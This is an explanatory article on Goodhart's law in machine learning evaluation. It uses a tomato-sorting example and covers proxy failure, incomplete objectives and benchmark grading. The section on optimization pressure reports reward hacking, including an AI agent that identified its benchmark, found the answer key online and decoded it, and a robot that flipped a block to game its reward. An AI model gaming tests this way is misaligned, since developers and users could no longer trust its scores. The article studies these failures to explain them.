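# Goodhart's law in machine learning evaluation: how a model can meet the metric and miss the target

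## The tomato example: a target, a proxy and pressure to score well

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to what it stands for once people try to raise it. The idea comes from economics, where central banks encountered the problem in the 1970s. It matters in machine learning because developers train models to increase a score, compare them by score, and often use scores to decide which one to release. A model can therefore score very well but do its intended job poorly.

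A tomato packing house, for example, wants ripe fruit, but checking ripeness properly means cutting the tomatoes open, so its sorting machine uses a color sensor, which passes red tomatoes and rejects the rest. Each evening the manager reads one figure, the share of the day's tomatoes that passed, and pays the crew a bonus when it goes up.

Ripe tomatoes are the *target*, what the people who set the test want. Redness is the *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the target. The *metric* is the rule that turns the proxy into a number, in this case the share of tomatoes in the batch that pass. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a process searches for whatever scores highest on the metric. A crew that tries something new every day and keeps whatever raises the score applies much more pressure than one that glances at the score once a month.

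*Goodhart's Law*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses these terms to state that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it comes under optimization pressure. In its example, a university promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, and some respond by splitting one paper into three.

### The numbers

The figures here are invented. A batch of 1,000 tomatoes contains 500 ripe ones. The sensor passes 90% of ripe fruit and 10% of unripe fruit, so 450 ripe and 50 unripe tomatoes go through. The score, which is the share of tomatoes that pass, is 50%. Of the tomatoes that pass, 90% are ripe, so a buyer could reasonably trust the sensor.

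Then the crew finds a treatment that colors the skin of unripe tomatoes without ripening them, and uses it on 400. The sensor passes 90% of these as well, or 360. Of the 100 untreated unripe tomatoes, 10 still pass. That makes 820 passing tomatoes in total, including the 450 ripe ones. The last column of the table shows the result if the crew had ripened those 400 tomatoes instead of coloring them.

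| | No treatment | 400 colored | 400 ripened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomatoes in the batch | 500 | 500 | 900 |
| Tomatoes passed | 500 | 820 | 820 |
| Ripe tomatoes among those passed | 450 | 450 | 810 |
| Share of passed tomatoes that are ripe | 90% | 55% | 99% |
| Score | 50% | 82% | 82% |

Coloring and ripening earn the same score. If coloring is easier, a crew that cares only about its bonus will color the tomatoes. The manager, who sees only the bottom row, can't tell which happened.

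The treatment changed the fruit, but the sensor works as before. It still registers red skin as red and passes 90% of ripe fruit. Before the treatment, red skin and ripeness nearly always came together, and the correlation between passing the sensor and being ripe was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. After the treatment, the correlation fell to 0.21.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, gives the general point in symbols. Let M be the proxy, V the value that people care about, and π a policy, meaning a way of acting. Then

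$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D_0}(M,V)>0 \;\;\not\Rightarrow\;\; \arg\max_{\pi} E^{\pi}[M] \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} E^{\pi}[V]$$

The left side is a correlation in a reference set of cases, D₀, which here is the untreated batch. The right side is the claim that whichever policy gives the highest expected M also gives the highest expected V. The left side does not establish the right side, because the correlation describes tomatoes as they arrived and the policy changes them. According to the same analysis, though, some proxies never become harmful, and stronger optimization does not always make the target worse. A lot depends on which actions are available. If the crew had known only how to ripen fruit, the sensor would have remained a good guide however large the bonus.

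### Where the pressure comes from in machine learning

For a model that writes software, the target is working code. A common proxy is whether the code passes unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and check the result. The metric is the share of tests passed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence at a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. Optimization pressure acts on these metrics both during training and when developers choose among versions of a model, and sometimes during the test itself.

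Training is the most direct way that pressure to score well acts on a model. A modern model has a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program runs the model on examples, computes a score, adjusts the parameters to improve the score, and repeats this many times. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) cite the textbook definition of this process as finding parameters θ that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ), a number that is lower when the model does better. By that definition, they argue, deep learning is a process in which a measure is the target. In the packing house, the sensor was at first used only to measure the fruit, whereas in training the score is used to change the model from the first step.

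DeepMind (2020) describes a robotics task in which a learning system had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. According to University of Illinois lecture slides, the reward, which is the number that training increases, was the height of the red block's bottom face. That is a sensible proxy because stacking the block raises its bottom face. But turning the block upside down also raises that face, and the system learned to flip it.

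Models can learn shortcuts of this kind on written tests too. *What does your benchmark actually measure?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple classifier on multiple-choice benchmarks using only the answer options, without the questions. Any score above chance comes from patterns in the options. The same essay reports that at least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark meant to test understanding of images together with text, can be answered without the images. A high score could therefore come from a model that understands images well or from one that barely uses them.

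Developers add further pressure after training. They usually build several versions of a model with different data or settings, run each on the benchmark and keep the best scorer. This selection still optimizes for the score, even though it changes no parameters. *Goodhart's Law in Your LLM Eval Suite* (2026) reports that one major lab privately tested 27 variants on Arena, a crowdsourced ranking of chatbots, and published only the top performer. Similarly, a packing house that tried 27 sorting machines and bought the one that passed the most fruit might well end up with the least strict sensor, without any change in the tomatoes.

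Competition increases the pressure to score well. In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, the organizer of a public challenge on AI safety recounts that entrants looked for loopholes in the safety metric that would raise their scores without making their tools safer. The organizers redesigned the metric for the following year and tried to find the next exploits before the entrants did. They advise anyone who designs a test to "always assume your evaluation setting is adversarial".

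The model itself can be a source of pressure while it takes a test. This was hardly possible when models only returned an answer. Many now work as agents that run programs, open files and search the web over many steps. An agent can look for ways to score highly during a single task, without any change to its parameters. The tomato equivalent is a sorting machine with a robotic arm and a pot of dye within reach. Rogero recounts that in March 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores highly by a route that does not achieve the target.

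These pressures call for different precautions. Keeping a benchmark's questions out of the training data doesn't stop developers from running 27 variants on it. An agent that can find the answer key can still cheat on a test that developers run only once, on a single model. The pressures also strengthen one another. When a model cheats successfully during training, the higher score reinforces the cheating, and a developer who then picks the highest-scoring version may be picking the one that cheats most.

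### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary aggregates, which are measures of the money in an economy, as targets to try to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil prices and other shocks could account for some of the breakdown, but it seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart calls this pattern remarkable in a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018). Gerald Bouey, who governed the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

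At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. He has since called it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

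Even a real regularity can collapse in this way. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) describes an imaginary country where sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, because couples buy rings, marry and have children. A government that wants slower population growth then restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without them, or have children without marrying, and the births happen anyway. Ring sales predicted births only under the customs of the time, and the policy gave people a reason to drop one of those customs.

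This argument is closely related to the economist Robert Lucas's critique, known as the Lucas critique, which says that people change their behavior when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. Goodhart regards his law as somewhat broader because the authorities who set a target also want to show that they have met it. They may adjust their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by others, to claim success. AI developers who publish scores for their own models are in a similar position.

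Goodhart later applied the law to machine learning himself. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest historical data and then publishes it, as a lender might with a credit score. The formula gives each input xⱼ a weight βⱼ. People whom the formula will score can shift an input by an amount a, at a cost of ca²/2, and they want the highest prediction they can get after paying that cost. Each of them shifts input j by βⱼ/c, and the prediction comes out too high by

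$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The error grows as manipulation gets easier. It also grows with the square of the weights, because people gain the most by faking the inputs with the largest weights. The statistician has the same problem as a packing house that tuned its sensor on untreated fruit.

Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." This wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities. She was restating a line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, from which an employer learns less about a student once everybody expects to get one. "Target" in her sentence means the number that people must hit. In the tomato example, that number is the score, and ripe fruit is the goal the score was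 meant to serve.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar conclusion, in versions dating back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. He thought achievement tests were a fair guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching, but a poor one once the purpose of teaching is to raise scores. Goodhart's sentence leaves out the distortion of the process, which in the tomato example happens when a crew that spends its days coloring tomatoes has less time to ripen any. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* groups both laws with similar effects in fields as different as ecology and machine learning, under the name "proxy failure", and proposes a single mechanism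 behind them.

Strathern's wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it makes a different claim. Goodhart described a relationship between a quantity the authorities could steer and one they cared about, and he expected that relationship to weaken under pressure. The slogan mentions only one quantity, and taken literally it rules out every numerical goal. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, offers two counterexamples. A thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of progress for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. In both cases the measured quantity is what people want to change, so there is no separate proxy whose link to the target could weaken. Davies concludes that targets should be set on the outcome itself, even when something related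 to it is easier to measure.

Thomas and Uminsky would allow fewer exceptions, since they hold that any metric is just a proxy. They have a point even about smallpox, where health officials count reported cases and a district under pressure could report fewer. But faking a low count of smallpox for long is much harder than dyeing a tomato, and that practical difference matters more than whether a perfect measure exists. Machine learning tasks vary in the same way. A computer can check a formal proof almost completely, but developers who want to train a model for helpful conversation can't measure it directly and have to settle for something like user ratings.

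## Why one number leaves out part of the target

The crew in the packing house raised its score by faking the color of the fruit. A score can also mislead people when nobody fakes anything, because it measures only part of what they want. A grower who selects for early, deep color gets tomatoes that really are red but may be watery, and the color sensor still passes them.

The argument runs as follows:

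1. The target has several attributes. Someone who buys good tomatoes wants sugar and aroma as well as color.
2. The metric responds to only some of them. A color sensor registers the skin and nothing underneath.
3. The attributes compete for something limited, such as the crew's hours or the energy that a plant can put into its fruit.
4. A process that pushes the metric as high as it will go therefore takes from the attributes that the metric omits. Giving some of those up costs no points, and it frees resources for the attributes that earn them.

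Any of the premises can be false in a particular case. Color and sugar might improve together without extra effort. A crew with time to spare can work on color without neglecting anything else. An omitted attribute may also matter very little. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of how the expected harm depends on details like these.

### Employees with several tasks

Economists studied this problem first. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employee who has several tasks, or one task with several aspects. Their opening example is the American controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the exam. Similarly, factory workers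 paid by the piece may produce more pieces of worse quality if their employer can't easily check quality. If quality is secure, they may wear out the shared machines instead.

In the model, an employee divides effort among n tasks, written t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer gains a benefit B(t) but can't observe the effort, only some noisy signals that average μ(t). The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate α for each signal. The employee then chooses the effort that maximizes

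$$\alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t)$$

This expression does not include the employer's benefit B, which affects the employee only through the rates the employer sets. Suppose an hour of either task is equally burdensome to the employee, but only one of the two tasks produces a signal. The employee then earns no extra pay for time spent on the other task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good, objective measure of some of the work. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for any other activity that competes for the same time. A precise test of basic skills therefore doesn't by itself justify tying teachers' pay to the scores. The employer can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone else.

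Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal designs incentives for an agent whose actions are hard to observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the design of reward functions for AI systems as closely related. A fixed wage works for employees because most people will do some of the job without a bonus, but it has no exact equivalent for a model. The nearest is to leave the metric out of training, and then the model keeps whatever behavior it already had.

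### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of the argument for machines. They describe the world by L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). A person's utility U(s) measures how good a state of the world is, and it rises with every attribute. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i can't fall below a floor bᵢ. The designers give the machine a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the machine changes the world to maximize that proxy.

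Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a state s*, every omitted attribute k has sunk to its floor:

$$s^*_k = b_k$$

If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, so the process had not yet reached the highest proxy value.

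Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. In the table below, the starting values are invented and every floor is zero.

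| | Start | Spare resources used up | Proxy at its maximum | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5 |
| Engagement quality | 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5 |
| Content diversity | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Community well-being | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Proxy (revenue + engagement) | 4 | 7.5 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Utility (all four) | 16 | 19.5 | 14.1 | 20 |

At first the system improves revenue and engagement with spare resources, and everybody gains. Once those resources run out, it can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, and utility ends up lower than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in utility in their own simulation, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

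Their main theorem concerns how bad the result can get. It needs the following set to be compact for every utility level u:

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

Compact here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction, so anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than u. This holds, roughly, when attributes have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources spent on one of them adds less utility than the last. Under this condition, for any level u, however low, maximizing any incomplete proxy that rises with each attribute it includes brings utility down to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers picked and whichever algorithm the machine uses.

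In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper, Neth argues that the part about floors leaves the theorem unable to explain when proxies fail. Neth's example has two attributes, x and y, with utility x + y, floors of zero and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy, x alone, gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where utility is about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one is a loss and the other a gain.

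Neth also finds the condition too demanding, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some level, every possible state is at least that good, so the set in the theorem is unbounded. But the failure can still occur when losses are limited. Neth rescales the utility in the example to lie between 0 and 1, keeping the ranking of states the same. The proxy still leads to the same poor corner, even though the theorem no longer applies.

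Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy makes the outcome worse than the starting point, because it drives every omitted attribute to its floor. In the example, the condition holds for someone who starts at 3 and 3 but fails for someone who starts at 2 and 2. People can often check it without mathematics, for instance by asking whether tomatoes with the least possible flavor would be worse than today's, however red they were. If so, nobody should push redness to its limit.

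Both versions describe where the process ends but not how long it takes to get there, so a developer can't use either result to predict that next month's model will be worse than this one. Neth acknowledges that a theory of the short run would need further assumptions about how the optimization proceeds.

The theorem about floors covers the color sensor, even though nobody wants redness for its own sake. As Neth points out, the proof requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it includes, but it doesn't require utility to rise with them. If redness and sugar compete for the same resources, maximizing redness drives sugar to its floor, even if redder tomatoes always had more sugar beforehand.

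### Tomatoes bred for an even color

Something similar happened with real tomatoes, which traditionally have a dark green "shoulder" around the stem before they ripen. Breeders preferred unripe fruit that was evenly pale green because growers could more easily judge when to harvest it. This preference spread a mutation called *uniform ripening* through most modern varieties. In 2012, Powell and colleagues traced the mutation to SlGLK2, a gene that controls the development of the fruit's chloroplasts, the green structures in which plants make sugar from light. A single extra letter of DNA cuts the gene's protein short, so the fruit has fewer chloroplasts and contains less sugar when ripe.

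Folta and Klee (2016), in *Sensory sacrifices when we mass-produce mass produce*, place the mutation in a longer history. Over about fifty years, breeders worked for large, perfect-looking fruit that resisted decay and shipped well. They treated flavor with "benign neglect" because it is so hard to measure: hundreds of compounds contribute to it, people perceive it differently, and assessing it takes laboratory equipment and panels of tasters. Growers also widely use another mutation, *rin*, which slows ripening and extends shelf life but may reduce flavor.

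Researchers can now estimate the effect of losing the gene. In *Reactivation of a loss-of-function SlGLK2 allele*, Ezura and Park (2026) worked with Micro-Tom, a miniature tomato that laboratories use as a model. They deleted 13 letters of DNA near the mutation, which let the plant make a working protein again. The green shoulder came back. Soluble solids in the ripe fruit, which are mostly sugars, rose about 17%, from 6.3 to 7.4 degrees Brix. Tocopherols, a family of compounds that includes vitamin E, rose by about two thirds. The fruit's size and weight stayed the same, and its content of lycopene, the main red pigment, didn't change significantly.

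Because the edited and unedited plants were otherwise nearly identical, this is good evidence that the gene itself makes the difference. But the evidence comes from a few plants of one small variety in a growth chamber, so the gain could be different in a commercial field. The result also differs from the formal argument, because the breeders weren't dividing a limited resource between color and sugar. One gene controlled both, so selecting for the visible effect also changed the invisible one. An omitted attribute can therefore suffer even when it doesn't compete with the measured one for a limited resource.

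Sugar is only a proxy for what people taste. Folta and Klee describe a study in which consumers rated 66 tomato varieties. The consumers found the heirloom Matina twice as sweet as Yellow Jelly Bean, although Matina had 10% less sugar. Matina contained more of certain aromatic compounds, which make fruit seem sweeter than it is. A breeder who replaced the color chart with a sugar meter would measure something closer to flavor, but could still breed the aroma out.

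Ethylene gas is a harder example. Packers can pick tomatoes while they are green and hard, ship them, and expose them to the gas shortly before sale. Unlike the packing-house dye, which only made tomatoes look ripe, ethylene ripens them. If the manager wants ripe fruit, gassed tomatoes meet the target and the sensor should pass them. But they may miss the target if the manager wants flavor and assumed that ripe fruit would have it. According to Folta and Klee, flavor depends partly on the stage at which growers harvest the fruit and how packers handle it afterwards. Whether the gas is legitimate or a way around the test depends on what the manager meant by "ripe", which nobody can learn by measuring the fruit.

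### Grading by accuracy alone

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute these partly to how benchmarks award points (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Users want a model that gives many right answers and few false ones, but this metric counts only the right answers.

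Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If it guesses, its expected score is p. If it answers "I don't know", its score is zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and loses no points if it is wrong. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

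Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Guessing stops paying at some point once errors cost something. If a wrong answer loses c points, the expected score of a guess is

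$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. To set a threshold t, the grader deducts t/(1−t) points for each error. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They recommend stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that the model can use it to decide whether to answer.

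OpenAI's summary compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |
| Right answers, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
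| Points per 100 questions, 1-point penalty | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking, so ranking by accuracy alone is right only if wrong answers are nearly harmless. Too large a penalty rewards refusing to answer, because at 1 point per error a model that refused every question would beat both.

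According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible while keeping incorrect answers to a minimum. From the start, the benchmark has recorded unattempted questions separately from wrong answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy leaves out this distinction, which is needed for a fairer comparison.

This comparison is good evidence that accuracy can hide a large difference between models, but much weaker evidence that grading caused the difference, since the two models differ in far more than how often they guess. For that claim, Kalai and colleagues rely on the incentive argument and their survey of benchmarks. They also accept that hallucinations begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the resulting model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.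 *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, keeps both parts of the explanation. Models would therefore still lack some rare facts under better grading, but they would no longer be rewarded for guessing at them.

### A better number, or more than one?

Decision theory gives a reason to doubt that single numbers are the problem. If a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, a single utility function can represent them. One such axiom is that somebody who prefers a to b, and b to c, also prefers a to c. A person who cares about sugar, aroma, price and color can therefore still have preferences that one number captures completely. On this view, the packing house simply chose the wrong number.

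The objection is correct but incomplete. Utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a single number, and a machine that maximized it would do no harm. The problem with SimpleQA scores is also easy to fix with a different single number that subtracts points for errors. In both cases, the damage comes from the attributes that the metric leaves out.

But the axioms guarantee only that a utility function exists, without specifying which one. As Neth observes, an AI system could obey every axiom and still kill everyone, because consistency doesn't limit which goals the system pursues. The manager who cares only about redness is consistent too. To write down the right number, people would have to measure every attribute that matters and know how to weigh them, and they use proxies because they can't do that.

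A benchmark also has many users with different preferences. A doctor checking a drug dose might want a penalty of 9 points per error, while a novelist looking for ideas might want none. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users. They write that if the instructions don't state a threshold, no model will be best for everyone unless it is always right. A single total also doesn't show a developer what to fix. With a 1-point penalty per error, a model that gets 22 answers right and 26 wrong scores −4, and so does one that gets 48 right and 52 wrong, although the first needs more knowledge and the second needs to guess less.

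Teams still have a practical reason to want one number. Developers who try dozens of versions of a model can't debate each one. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and teacher, advises them to choose one metric to maximize and set thresholds for the others. A team might look for the most accurate model among those that answer within a tenth of a second. For SimpleQA, it could maximize accuracy among models that get no more than 30% of questions wrong. That rule would reject o4-mini, and the team wouldn't have to agree on exactly how much to penalize an error.

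In the theorem's terms, a threshold raises an attribute's minimum. Optimization can still push the attribute down to the threshold, because exceeding it doesn't improve the score, but no lower. How well this protects the attribute depends largely on where the team sets the threshold. A rule that tomatoes must reach 6 degrees Brix would have let the uniform-ripening mutation through in Micro-Tom, because fruit with the mutation measured 6.3. A threshold also can't protect an attribute that nobody measures, such as aroma in a packing house that has only a color sensor and a sugar meter. Ng's method works well for deciding quickly among attributes a team already tracks, but it doesn't help the team find the ones it has missed.

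### What is wrong with proxies

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects to metrics for a different reason. In 2024 work on what he calls value capture, he describes people who begin with rich and subtle values, encounter a simplified version of them, usually a number, and come to be guided by that version instead. Someone who starts walking for their health, for instance, may end up caring mainly about their step count.

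Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases but thinks distortion alone doesn't explain it. Every proxy by definition leaves out part of what people value, and people use proxies because they need some way to decide when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore uses Actual Balance to explain when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. On this account, value capture is often harmful because it directs effort away from things that matter until people are worse off than when they began. A proxy that people optimize only a little may do no harm.

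The same approach gives a rough rule for when a better measure is worthwhile. Neth defines the ideal loss as the utility of the best possible state minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. In the example with x and y, these are about 6.64 and 4.25, so the loss is about 2.4. Measuring and maximizing the real target is worthwhile if doing so uses up less utility than that. Nobody can calculate the loss exactly for a real product without knowing the utility function, but the comparison is still the right one to make. A packing house that loses customers over bland fruit should compare those losses with the price of a tasting panel.

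Neth's account is more useful than Nguyen's to a developer choosing a metric, because it identifies conditions that somebody can check. But it doesn't fully replace Nguyen's, because Neth holds true utility fixed and judges every outcome by it, while in value capture the person's own standard changes. One remedy Neth suggests is to optimize a proxy until things start to get worse and then stop. That requires somebody who can still recognize "worse", and a manager who has come to think of a good tomato as a red one will see no reason to stop.

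Research communities may be vulnerable to this too. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks now organize AI research as well as evaluate it, because they influence which projects look worth funding or publishing. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a method called support vector machines did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, so researchers shifted their attention to it. Those benchmarks couldn't measure how much neural networks, which later became the basis of nearly all modern AI, would improve with more data and faster chips.

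This is one episode, picked in hindsight, and benchmarks also helped to correct the mistake when a neural network's success on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet brought the field back in 2012. Lotfi and colleagues worry that if one kind of test decides everything in a field, an idea may disappear before anyone discovers the merits that the test can't measure. They don't think that benchmarking was an error.

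When an AI system passes a test of intelligence and critics ask for a different test, others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks asking for a new test is often reasonable, because the old one was only a proxy for intelligence, and a system that passes it can reveal what the test left out. This defense is convincing only when the critics can name the missing attribute and propose a way to test for it.

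## Four ways a proxy and its target come apart

A fruit's redness can stop tracking its ripeness for several reasons, and a fix for one may not fix another. If the sensor sometimes reads an unripe fruit as red by chance, a second sensor will catch many of the errors, but if somebody has dyed the fruit, both sensors will read it as red.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from its target in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then defined them more carefully. Regressional and extremal failures can occur when someone only chooses among existing items. A causal failure requires someone to change the items or the measurement, and an adversarial failure requires a second party with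 its own goal.

### Regressional: the winner was partly lucky

Few metrics measure their target exactly. A very high score usually comes partly from good performance on the target and partly from measurement error that raised the score, so picking the highest score selects for both.

Suppose the manager wants the ripest tomato in a batch of 1,000. Let G be a tomato's true ripeness and Z the sensor's error, which has nothing to do with G. The reading is

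$$M = G + Z$$

Both G and Z follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

1. The largest of n draws from this distribution averages about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, according to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For n = 1,000 that is 3.24, so the ripest tomato in the batch has a ripeness of about 3.2.
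2. The readings vary more than ripeness does. The two variances add up to 2, which makes the standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The expected maximum grows by the same factor, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, so the highest reading averages about 4.6.
3. Given a reading m, the expected ripeness is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = \frac{m}{2}$$

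The tomato with the highest reading therefore has a true ripeness of about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general version of this formula. The same steps give the averages for other batch sizes:

| Tomatoes in the batch | Highest reading | True ripeness of that tomato | Ripest tomato in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
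| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Selection still helps here. Tomatoes picked at random have an average ripeness of 0, while one at 2.3 is riper than about 99% of the batch, and searching a bigger batch finds an even riper one. But the gain is only half of what the reading suggests, so a manager with no other information should choose the tomato with the highest reading and halve that reading to estimate its ripeness.

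A fresh measurement reveals a regressional failure by removing the exaggeration. If the manager tests the winning tomato again with an independent sensor, the second reading will be 2.3 on average. The target also keeps rising with the metric, but more slowly.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is largest when the options hardly differ. If three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard normal error, the highest estimate will average 0.85 purely by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a correction for this effect to language model leaderboards.

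The same thing happens in AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves, measure each one and keep the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that, when the measurements are fresh, the measured gain of the best of K changes exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that is real, σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With the tomato numbers, h² is 1/2, σ is 1.41 and κ_K is 3.24, which gives the same gap of 2.3.

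Such a system can also make itself worse. Suppose a change lowers true performance by e points, and the measurement error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the change appears to raise performance by about half of e. Picking the candidate with the highest measured score is still better than picking one at random, but the system should adopt that candidate only if its expected true gain, after allowing for the error, is above zero.

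Knowing how a metric's errors behave can help people choose a better option, as well as predict its true value more accurately. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a measurement that is always either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability, when true values have a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, and a reading of −8 means 2. Someone who knows this would pick the option with the lower reading, but few real metrics have errors that are so easy to subtract.

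### Extremal: the relation fails outside the familiar range

In an extremal failure, the search reaches cases unlike those in which people saw the proxy track the target. Redder tomatoes are generally riper, but the reddest of all may have stayed on the vine too long and gone soft. A manager who has seen only normally picked fruit may still conclude that the reddest is the best. Garrabrant's own example is basketball, where height helps, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

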